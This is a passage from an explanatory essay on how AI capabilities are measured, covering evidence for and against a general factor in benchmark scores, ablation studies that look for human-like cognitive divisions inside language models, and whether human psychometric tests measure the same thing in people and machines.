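Several attempts to explain away the general factor have failed. Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark so that newer models would not rank higher just for being new. All ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance.

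Scores also correlate across subjects. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* compared 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between those in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. If each category depended on its own ability, and those abilities developed independently, the correlation between categories should be much lower than the correlation within them. Haznitrama and colleagues' three cognitive tests were designed to be narrow, but across ten models their combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks.

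Most language models have similar architectures and start by learning to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, which could plausibly give them a general ability. Epoch AI points out that this training, on largely unselected web pages, was enough for language models to overtake programs that specialists had built for particular language tasks. This one method improved performance on many tasks that its developers had not singled out, as we would expect if it had strengthened a general ability.

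A single scale is also useful. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI bases on 41 benchmarks, gives each model one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, places models and benchmarks on the same scale, much as a chess site rates both players and puzzles. If two models were run on different benchmarks, they can then be compared through other models that were run on both.

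Using such an index doesn't require believing in a general ability. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes measuring how widely a system succeeds, without assuming that a hidden "intelligence" causes the success. The measure is based on how the system's success rate falls as tasks get harder. If two systems have the same average, one that fails only on the hardest tasks counts as more general than one that also fails on trivial ones. But the measure needs an agreed order of difficulty, and people and AI systems find different things hard.

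### The case for several abilities

A single number per AI system doesn't capture some consistent differences in their scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) examined 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and found that a model's scores can be roughly reconstructed from two numbers but not from one.

Epoch AI also found a second component, of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it tended to do well at tasks that involve operating a computer and badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on models that can write software independently, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If a single ability lay behind all these tasks, that work should have improved their mathematics as well.

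Some other results also suggest more than one ability. Ilić and Gignac needed a second factor to make their model fit. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) identified three linked factors in more than 1,500 models: general problem solving, following instructions and mathematics. Haznitrama and colleagues' tests as a whole correlated with the standard benchmarks, but scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices had a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average, in a sample of at most ten models.

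Including people in the comparison makes a single scale harder to defend. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results to Epoch AI's scale and notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models. No single order of difficulty fits both groups, so the analysis also includes a version with four separate skills.

A small second factor can matter a lot to someone choosing a system. Suppose that models' overall levels range from 20 to 80, and that a few models score 15 points lower in mathematics than their overall level suggests. The overall level will account for nearly all the variance. But if a buyer is choosing between two models at level 75, and only one has this weakness, the buyer can distinguish them only by their mathematics scores.

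### How a general factor can arise without a general ability

Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of *g*. Psychometric *g* is a statistical pattern in which all the tests load on a first factor or component. Psychological *g* is a single thing in the mind that causes this pattern. The AI studies clearly establish psychometric *g*, but at least five causes other than psychological *g* could produce it.

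A developer with more computing power can train a model with more parameters, and can also train it for longer on more text. Newer small models often beat older large ones. Kearns removed the effect of parameter count from the scores, but these other advantages remain and could raise many separate abilities at once.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that correlations are higher when a sample covers many years and has many missing scores, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Krakauer reduced this problem by removing the time trend, but that could not correct for differences between rich and poor developers in the same year.

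Counting related models as independent can make the evidence for one general ability look stronger than it is. Anyone can download an open model, train it a little further and submit it to a leaderboard under a new name. Suppose a leaderboard has 300 versions of a strong model and 300 of a weak one. If the strong versions do better at both history and arithmetic, the two subjects will correlate highly across the 600 entries, but the evidence amounts to a comparison of two models. The leaderboard that Kearns used had 4,576 models but only 64 architectures. Ilić and Gignac's largest cut removed models with similar names and the same number of parameters, but this method can't detect related models with different names. The study of 1,500 models adjusted for the base model that each one came from.

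AI systems' scores may correlate highly partly because the tests are similar. Most benchmarks consist of written questions about knowledge, mathematics or code. In people, too, verbal tests correlate more highly with one another (0.55 to 0.60) than tests of all kinds do. Ilić and Gignac found a higher correlation of 0.73 for AI, but part of the remaining gap comes from the length of the tests. Random error lowers correlations, and it affects longer tests less. AI systems can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so their tests can be longer. Among the six shortest AI tests, the average correlation was 0.63.

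The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that test scores can correlate because each test draws on many small, unrelated processes and any two tests share some of them. Suppose there are 100 independent processes of equal importance, and each test uses 60 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share about 36 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. Because every pair of tests will correlate at roughly this level, factor analysis will find a strong general factor, even though none of the 100 processes is a general ability.

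Thomson's explanation suits AI benchmarks well. Nearly all of them require a system to understand written English, follow instructions and answer in a certain format, so a system that is poor at any of these will lose marks in both history and physics. Prunty and colleagues' ratings fit this explanation, since almost every item in their battery required language and information integration.

### Differences between systems and structure within one

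Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated and each requires its own work, but developers do all of that work because customers want systems that can do many things.

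In a hypothetical world, every AI system has one part for memory and another for planning, and neither part affects the other. Developers A to E have different budgets, but each splits its money evenly between the two parts. Developer F spends almost everything on memory, and G spends almost everything on planning.

| System | Memory score | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 35 |
| B | 51 | 38 |
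| C | 58 | 52 |
| D | 71 | 57 |
| E | 78 | 68 |
| F | 80 | 30 |
| G | 40 | 70 |

Memory and planning scores correlate at 0.97 across systems A to E because the systems have different budgets. A researcher who tested only these five would find one factor and might call it general ability. But switching off the planning part of system C would leave its memory score unchanged at 58.

Adding F and G brings the correlation down to −0.02, although A to E themselves have not changed. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* points out that in real studies, too, the dimensions that factor analysis finds are valid only for the population of models tested. A new developer with unusual priorities could change those dimensions.

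As with people, an ability that every AI system has to the same degree produces no factor, even if every test depends on it. Low correlations between test scores across systems are therefore as inconclusive as high ones about whether the abilities within each system are separate.

### Which samples and tests would help?

A better sample would include one model from each independently trained base, released at about the same time and trained with similar amounts of computing power. It would also include systems like F and G, whose developers had unusual priorities. Such a sample is hard to find. Haznitrama and colleagues treat 100 models as the minimum for a valid factor analysis, but only seven organisations made the 39 models in Krakauer's dataset. Researchers could train many small models instead, but the results might not apply to large ones.

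The tests also need to be broader, with several tests of each ability in different formats, such as spatial reasoning in words, pictures and a simulated world. If abilities are separate, scores on a written spatial test should correlate more strongly with scores on a spatial test in pictures than with scores on a written test of social understanding. If the two written tests correlate more strongly, the format may matter more than the ability. The tests must also be hard enough that the best systems don't all get full marks.

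Experiments could distinguish the deep view from the contingent view more directly than another factor analysis of existing scores could, because the two views predict different results.

| Experiment | If one general ability dominates | If developers improve separate abilities together |
|---|---|---|
| Give existing models a private test of something unusual | Scores follow the models' overall ranking | Scores follow the overall ranking weakly or not at all |
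| Train copies of one model only on planning | Memory improves too | Memory stays about the same |
| Add systems whose developers had unusual priorities | Correlations stay high | Correlations fall |

Epoch AI proposes the private test but sees two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what models were trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks also tend to attract attention when leading models do badly on them, so the best-known "unusual" tests are a biased selection.

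The training experiment avoids both difficulties because the researchers decide what the copies learn. It needs a comparison group that gets the same amount of training on unrelated material in the same format. Otherwise, the copies might improve on the memory test only because they have become better at following instructions. The result would probably fall between the two extremes. If planning rose by 20 points and memory by 15, an overall score would be a good guide to what training does. If memory rose by only 2, developers would have to work on memory separately, and buyers would have reason to test it separately.

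## Do the divisions found in human minds hold inside AI systems?

Test scores alone can't show whether two abilities depend on different parts of a system. One way to find out is to see which abilities suffer when a part is damaged, and neuropsychologists have long studied patients with brain damage to do this. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) summarises research on people with damage confined to the brain's language areas. These patients have serious trouble with language, but they can largely still do arithmetic, reason and understand other minds.

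### What a dissociation shows

When damage impairs one ability and spares another, psychologists call the result a dissociation. A single dissociation is weak evidence that the abilities are separate, because the impaired one may simply be more fragile. A double dissociation rules that out. Here is an invented example:

| | Language score | Arithmetic score |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 90 | 90 |
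| Damage to part 1 | 40 | 88 |
| Damage to part 2 | 87 | 35 |

Damage can ruin arithmetic and leave language almost intact. This could not happen if the two abilities shared the same machinery and language were only the more fragile one, so at least some of what each ability needs must be separate.

A damage experiment gives stronger evidence than a correlation because it compares a system with itself, so differences between systems in budget, age or training can't explain the result. It can also reveal an ability that every system has to the same degree, which factor analysis can't detect.

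Researchers damage a language model by ablation, which means switching off or altering some of its units, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The damage counts as selective only if ablating the chosen units does more harm than ablating the same number of other units, and if it harms the target ability more than other abilities. Several well-known experiments meet the first condition but not the second.

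### Units that respond to language

AlKhamissi and colleagues used a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words, and picked out the units whose activity differed most between the two. They then disabled up to 1% of the units in ten models.

Before the damage, every model completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". After losing 1% of its units, Mistral-7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When the researchers removed the same number of randomly chosen units instead, it completed the sentence correctly. Removing only 0.125% of the language units clearly lowered performance on three language benchmarks.

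The comparison with random units shows that the chosen units matter for language, but not that they matter only for language. A model that can no longer write a sentence will also fail a written reasoning test. In an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where AlKhamissi works, the researchers compare the damaged models to stroke patients who lose language and little else. But AlKhamissi says in the same article that it is an open question whether a damaged model that accepts images could still identify objects or do mathematics.

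The damage may also have been more general than it looked. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that a few units in a language model can be up to 20 times as active as others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activity tends to find these outliers, and changing them even slightly can severely impair the model. Setting any unit to zero can also do harm, because the rest of the model rarely receives that value in normal use.

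Hanna and colleagues searched five models for a circuit for each of ten tasks. A circuit here is a small set of connections that can do at least 85% as well as the whole model when all the other connections carry misleading information. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five tested its use, such as keeping track of which object is in which box.

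If models had a single language area, the circuits for the five tasks on form should share many connections, but they shared few. Of all the connections in either of two circuits, the median share found in both was 15% for two tasks on form and 11% for one task of each kind. However, circuits for form did better on other tasks of form than on tasks of use, and circuits for use did better on other tasks of use. The two kinds of task may therefore depend on different processes without occupying two distinct areas.

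### Searching for theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units that specialise in reasoning or in understanding minds. They found convincing reasoning units in only three of the ten models, and units for understanding minds in four.

A larger test by some of the same researchers, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), covered 16 models, five of which accept images. To find theory-of-mind units, the researchers compared activity during ten stories about a false belief with activity during ten about an outdated photograph. To find mathematics units, they compared activity during hard sums with activity during easy ones. They ablated the most active 1% of units, the least active 1% and a random 1%.

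Ablating units linked to one ability did not selectively harm that ability. Ablating the supposed theory-of-mind units did not harm theory-of-mind scores significantly more than the control ablations did. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the mathematics units did more harm than ablating the theory-of-mind units. On a mathematics benchmark, ablating the least active units did the most harm.

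This could mean that models have no separate machinery for theory of mind, or that the researchers missed it. The photograph stories are a sensible control for people because human brains respond differently to beliefs and photographs. But Sahin and colleagues found that open models handle both partly through the same components. If so, subtracting the response to photograph stories from the response to belief stories would remove much of what the researchers were looking for.

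In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for theory of mind in models' weights instead of their units. They estimated which weights most affected performance on false-belief stories, then excluded those that were also important for predicting ordinary text. Altering as few as 0.001% of the weights, selected this way, cut Qwen2.5-7B's average score on a set of false-belief stories and their controls from 67% to 43%, while the models could still predict ordinary text almost as well. Altering random weights did not cause a similar drop in the score.

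Further tests by Wu and colleagues show that these weights are not a theory-of-mind module. Most of the altered models also did worse on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and made more mistakes when copying a passage of text. The weights affect how a model tracks word positions. The answer to a false-belief test depends on who was present when something moved, so a model that cannot follow word positions will fail the test, however well it can infer beliefs.

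The size of the effect should also be treated with caution, because Wu and colleagues tried several amounts of damage on each model and reported the one that lowered theory-of-mind scores most. Even so, the average score of one Qwen model stayed at about 38%. Its accuracy on stories about a mislabelled container rose from 19% to 55%, while its accuracy on versions where someone tells the character what is inside fell from 77% to 40%. We would expect this pattern if the damaged model simply repeated the label more often.

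### A broader test in 2026

The best evidence for human-like divisions comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They gave six open models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, 46 tasks that covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They chose these four kinds of task because neuroscientists associate each with a different network in the human brain.

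Each task consists of pairs of questions that differ in one detail and have different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" calls for "are", while "The key on the table" calls for "is". The researchers gave every neuron (a unit inside one of the model's layers) a score for its influence on the answer:

score = (activity on the original − activity on the altered version) × effect on the answer

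The last term, the neuron's effect, is how much the model's preference for the right answer changes when the neuron's activity changes slightly. Suppose one neuron's activity is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and its effect is 0.4. Its score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Another neuron's activity is 6 for "keys" and 1 for "key", but its effect is only 0.02, so its score is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. AlKhamissi's method would rank the second neuron higher because it uses only activity, which differs more between the two words in that neuron.

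Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, about 1,300 to 2,500 depending on the model. Two tasks of the same kind shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks of different kinds. When a program sorted the tasks into four groups by the neurons they shared, the groups closely matched the four kinds of task.

The researchers then tested whether disrupting the neurons from one task would lower accuracy on another. While a model answered a question, they replaced those neurons' activity with their activity for the altered version of the question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks were of the same kind and by 2.5% when they were not. The table breaks down these results.

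| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Harm its neurons do to other tasks of the same kind | Harm its neurons do to other kinds | Harm other kinds' neurons do to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Language | 8 | 20.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

For language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning, the damage was selective in both directions, a double dissociation. The result for social reasoning was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. The headline figure of 25.9% is weighted heavily towards formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 same-kind pairs. If all four kinds counted equally, the average would be about 19%.

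Tasks of the same kind also tend to share vocabulary, so they might use the same neurons even if they don't rely on a shared ability. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, an old model that represents word meanings but can't do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. They also found that overlap in neurons carried information beyond similarity in meaning. The layout of the questions remains a concern because seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two solved examples, so some of the shared neurons may handle the template rather than the physics.

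The separation is clearest among the most influential neurons. In one model, ablating the top 0.05% cut accuracy by 15% on tasks of the same kind and about 1% on others. With the top 5%, the figures were 43% and 17%. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for grammar. Ablating the 0.5% of units most involved in grammar reduced scores on a grammar test by 5.3%, compared with 1.0% for random units. With 5% of units, the figures were 15.2% and 12.7%. The models seem to have a small group of specialised units for each kind of task, along with other units that many tasks share.

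Jamaa and Han reached such different conclusions about similar models partly because Jamaa chose units by how active they were, while Han chose neurons by how much they influenced the answer. Han's social tasks were also simpler. Many involved working out how someone felt from a description of one event, such as winning a competition, while Jamaa used long stories and conversations in which several people knew different things.

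We can learn little from either experiment about the capabilities in most AI profiles. Han's tasks include no tests of episodic memory, planning or navigation, and the models had to answer without first reasoning in writing. The four kinds of task don't correspond to the usual families of capabilities. In people, the brain network for formal reasoning also supports working memory and attention, which Prunty and colleagues list separately from reasoning.

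Developers can also build the divisions in. Han and colleagues cite a 2026 model from AlKhamissi's group, the Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, whose modules specialise as brain networks do. It kept its reasoning performance and became easier to interpret and steer. This shows that a model can work well with human-like divisions, but not that ordinary models develop them.

### What training and prompting change

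Abilities can also improve independently. If one change to a model raises ability A but not B, and another raises B but not A, the result resembles a double dissociation, but without any damage.

The ADeLe profiles by Zhou and colleagues show a pattern of this kind. Knowledge rose with a model's size, while reasoning and the understanding of other minds were higher in models that write out their reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought). These included small DeepSeek models made by distillation, which trains one model on the output of a stronger one. Distillation evidently passed on a way of reasoning more easily than factual knowledge.

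This is good evidence that knowledge and reasoning can improve separately. It provides no evidence that reasoning and social understanding are separate, because the same models did better on both. The comparison is also less controlled than an ablation, since the models differed in more than size and chain-of-thought. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model in different ways and test each copy on all of these abilities.

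Prompts are easier to vary than training. As described earlier, writing down coordinates helped GPT-4 with StepGame's text puzzles, but writing out its steps did not help GPT-5.5 with the picture puzzles in *StateSight*. Two tests of "spatial reasoning" may therefore be hard for different reasons, though the evidence is weak because the models differ. Giving one model both tests, with and without an instruction to write out its working, would test this.

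### The argument over human categories

Even if some divisions carry over, critics doubt that categories from psychology are the right way to describe machines. Psychologists validated their tests on people, so they know that a person who can't repeat five digits backwards will probably struggle with long instructions. Nobody can assume that the same link holds in a language model.

A second objection is that a machine can reach the same answer as a person through a different process. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like answers. Its main example is Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that other researchers trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its creators presented it as a step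 towards a unified theory of cognition.

Da Pelo and colleagues reply that a system trained to reproduce human choices will reproduce them, whatever happens inside it. They tested this with a standard experiment in which people make two linked choices to win a reward. Some other language models, given only a description of the task's structure and no special training on it, matched human behaviour about as well as Centaur did. They also found that models without Centaur's training could match human brain activity to a similar degree.

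This is a strong objection to using Centaur to explain the human mind, but a weaker one to a capability profile, which describes what a system can do. Da Pelo and colleagues point out that an aeroplane can't explain how birds fly, because it flies by different mechanisms. We can still measure how far an aeroplane flies, even though it doesn't fly like a bird.

Dhar and colleagues object to the idea that any hidden trait explains a system's success. They imagine engineers building a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer trains it on all three sports, while another first looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence", a step Dhar and colleagues consider unnecessary. They also report that models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles poorly predict which models users prefer.

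The robot example is a good argument against a vague trait such as athletic intelligence, but a weaker one against a specific trait. If we know the robot has poor balance, we can predict trouble in all three sports, and in tennis too. A trait is worth including if it improves predictions about tasks nobody has tested yet. ADeLe's demand ratings made such predictions better than predictors based on the wording of the questions, although the ability scores predicted less well.

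Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind define each faculty by what a system accomplishes, which avoids the question of mechanism. By this definition, a brain, a context window or a database can provide memory. The researchers also say that cognitive tests can help explain a system's failures but can't replace tests of the work it will do.

Their position is sound as long as a profile only describes results, but it is harder to defend when someone uses the profile to make predictions. In people, a low memory score predicts many other failures because the same mechanism is involved. If a language model uses one mechanism to recall a conversation and another to recall facts about a customer, a single memory score will be misleading, however neutral its definition. Evaluators therefore can't ignore mechanisms entirely, but they can test a profile's predictions before they understand the mechanisms.

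Human categories can also mislead evaluators, who may credit a system with a human ability because its answers look human, or deny that it has an ability because it works in an unfamiliar way or answers in the wrong format.

### The claim that CHC and language models are incompatible

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) makes the most sweeping case against human categories. Reddy tests models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on four broad abilities from the CHC model of human intelligence, and concludes that applying CHC to language models is a "fundamental category error".

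Reddy scored 1,800 answers both by exact matching, which accepts only answers identical to the expected one, and by having a language model judge whether they contained the right idea. On general knowledge, all eight models in the results scored 100% by exact matching but only 25% to 62% according to the judge. Reddy says this would be statistically impossible if the measurement were valid, and attributes it to a mismatch between human tests and machine minds.

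A scoring fault is a much better explanation. The judge should have accepted every answer, because an answer identical to the expected one must contain the right idea. In the paper's own example, a model's answer gives Paris as the capital of France and adds some history, so it fails exact matching but the judge accepts it. The results show the opposite pattern. The abstract also contradicts itself, describing exact-match accuracy on general knowledge as close to zero in one sentence and as 100% in the next.

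The paper's theorems don't support its conclusion either. In one, Reddy states that the general factor in language models is a function of correlations in the training data, constraints of the architecture, sensitivity to prompts, and effects of how the model splits up text. He adds that these have nothing in common with the causes of the general factor in people. The paper offers no proof, so this is a hypothesis and not a theorem.

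Reddy's "impossibility theorem" puts the chance that eight models would all get full marks on 50 questions at (1/2⁵⁰)⁸, or about 10⁻¹²⁰. This assumes that each answer is a guess with a 50% chance of being right, but a model that knows an answer isn't guessing. By the same reasoning, it would be impossible for eight adults to all get full marks on 50 sums like 2 + 2.

Scores at the ceiling mean only that the test was too easy to distinguish the models, or that the marking was wrong. They can't show whether CHC fits, because a test on which every model gets the same score can't correlate with other tests. The ceiling also affects the paper's main statistic, a correlation of 0.175 between the two scoring methods across all four abilities. For fluid reasoning alone, the correlation was 0.685.

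Even the IQ scores don't match the accuracy figures. The judge scored Claude 3 Opus higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four abilities, yet Reddy gives Claude an IQ of 85 and Gemini an IQ of 121.

The paper does illustrate a real problem with exact matching, which can mark a model down for giving a full answer. Better marking would fix this without abandoning human categories. Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models provides better evidence for doubting that CHC fits language models, because a structure with four CHC abilities failed to fit the scores.

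### Does a test measure the same thing in people and machines?

Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance across two populations if it measures the same thing, on the same scale, in both. Two test-takers with the same level of the ability then have the same chance of passing each item, whichever population they come from. Psychologists check for this when they translate a test, for instance, because a word that is common in English may be rare in Finnish.

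Suppose a theory-of-mind test has three items, and we compare people and AI models who average 60% on it. The figures are invented.

| Item | People who pass | AI models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| A standard false-belief story | 55% | 75% |
| A short story with a transparent bag | 85% | 35% |
| A belief about someone else's belief | 40% | 70% |
| **Average** | **60%** | **60%** |

The averages are equal, but the item that people find easiest is the hardest for the models. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. A score of 60% would mean that a person has trouble with complicated beliefs but that a model has trouble identifying what a character can see, so comparing the two totals would be meaningless.

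The check matches people with models by total score, but if most of the items are unfair to one side, the totals are unfair too. Researchers therefore try to find a few anchor items that work the same way in both populations, and match test-takers on those.

With several tests of each ability, factor analysis allows stricter checks, usually in this order:

1. The same tests group together in both populations. If digit span belongs with n-back in people but with reading in AI systems, the comparison ends here.
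2. Each test depends on its factor equally strongly in both. Otherwise, a ten-point gain in a score could reflect a large improvement in one population and a small one in the other.
3. Test-takers with the same level of the factor get the same expected score. If AI systems get extra marks on a memory test because they can reread the list, it fails this check, and their average can't be compared with people's.

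Some results suggest that the divisions found in human minds don't always hold in AI systems. In the digit span tests by Hou and colleagues, described earlier, models did better than people at repeating nine digits in order but worse at reversing three. If both tasks measured one ability in the same way in both populations, the group with more of it should have done better on both. The two scores therefore shouldn't be combined into one figure for comparing models with people.

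Full checks would require scores from many people and many independently developed AI systems on the same items. Enough people are available, but there may be too few independent systems for factor analysis. Burnell and colleagues' plan to test large samples of people under the same conditions as AI systems would provide the human scores. However, the digit span results show that identical conditions don't guarantee invariance.

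For a single AI system, a simpler check is whether any people with the same total score passed and failed roughly the same items. If the system fails items that nearly all of those people pass, its total doesn't have its usual meaning. Evaluators can also test whether scores predict the same things outside the test for AI systems as for people. Suppose people who score 70% on a planning test can usually schedule a week of deliveries, but AI systems with the same score usually can't. The test may still be useful for ranking AI systems, but it can't support a claim that one of them plans as well as a person.
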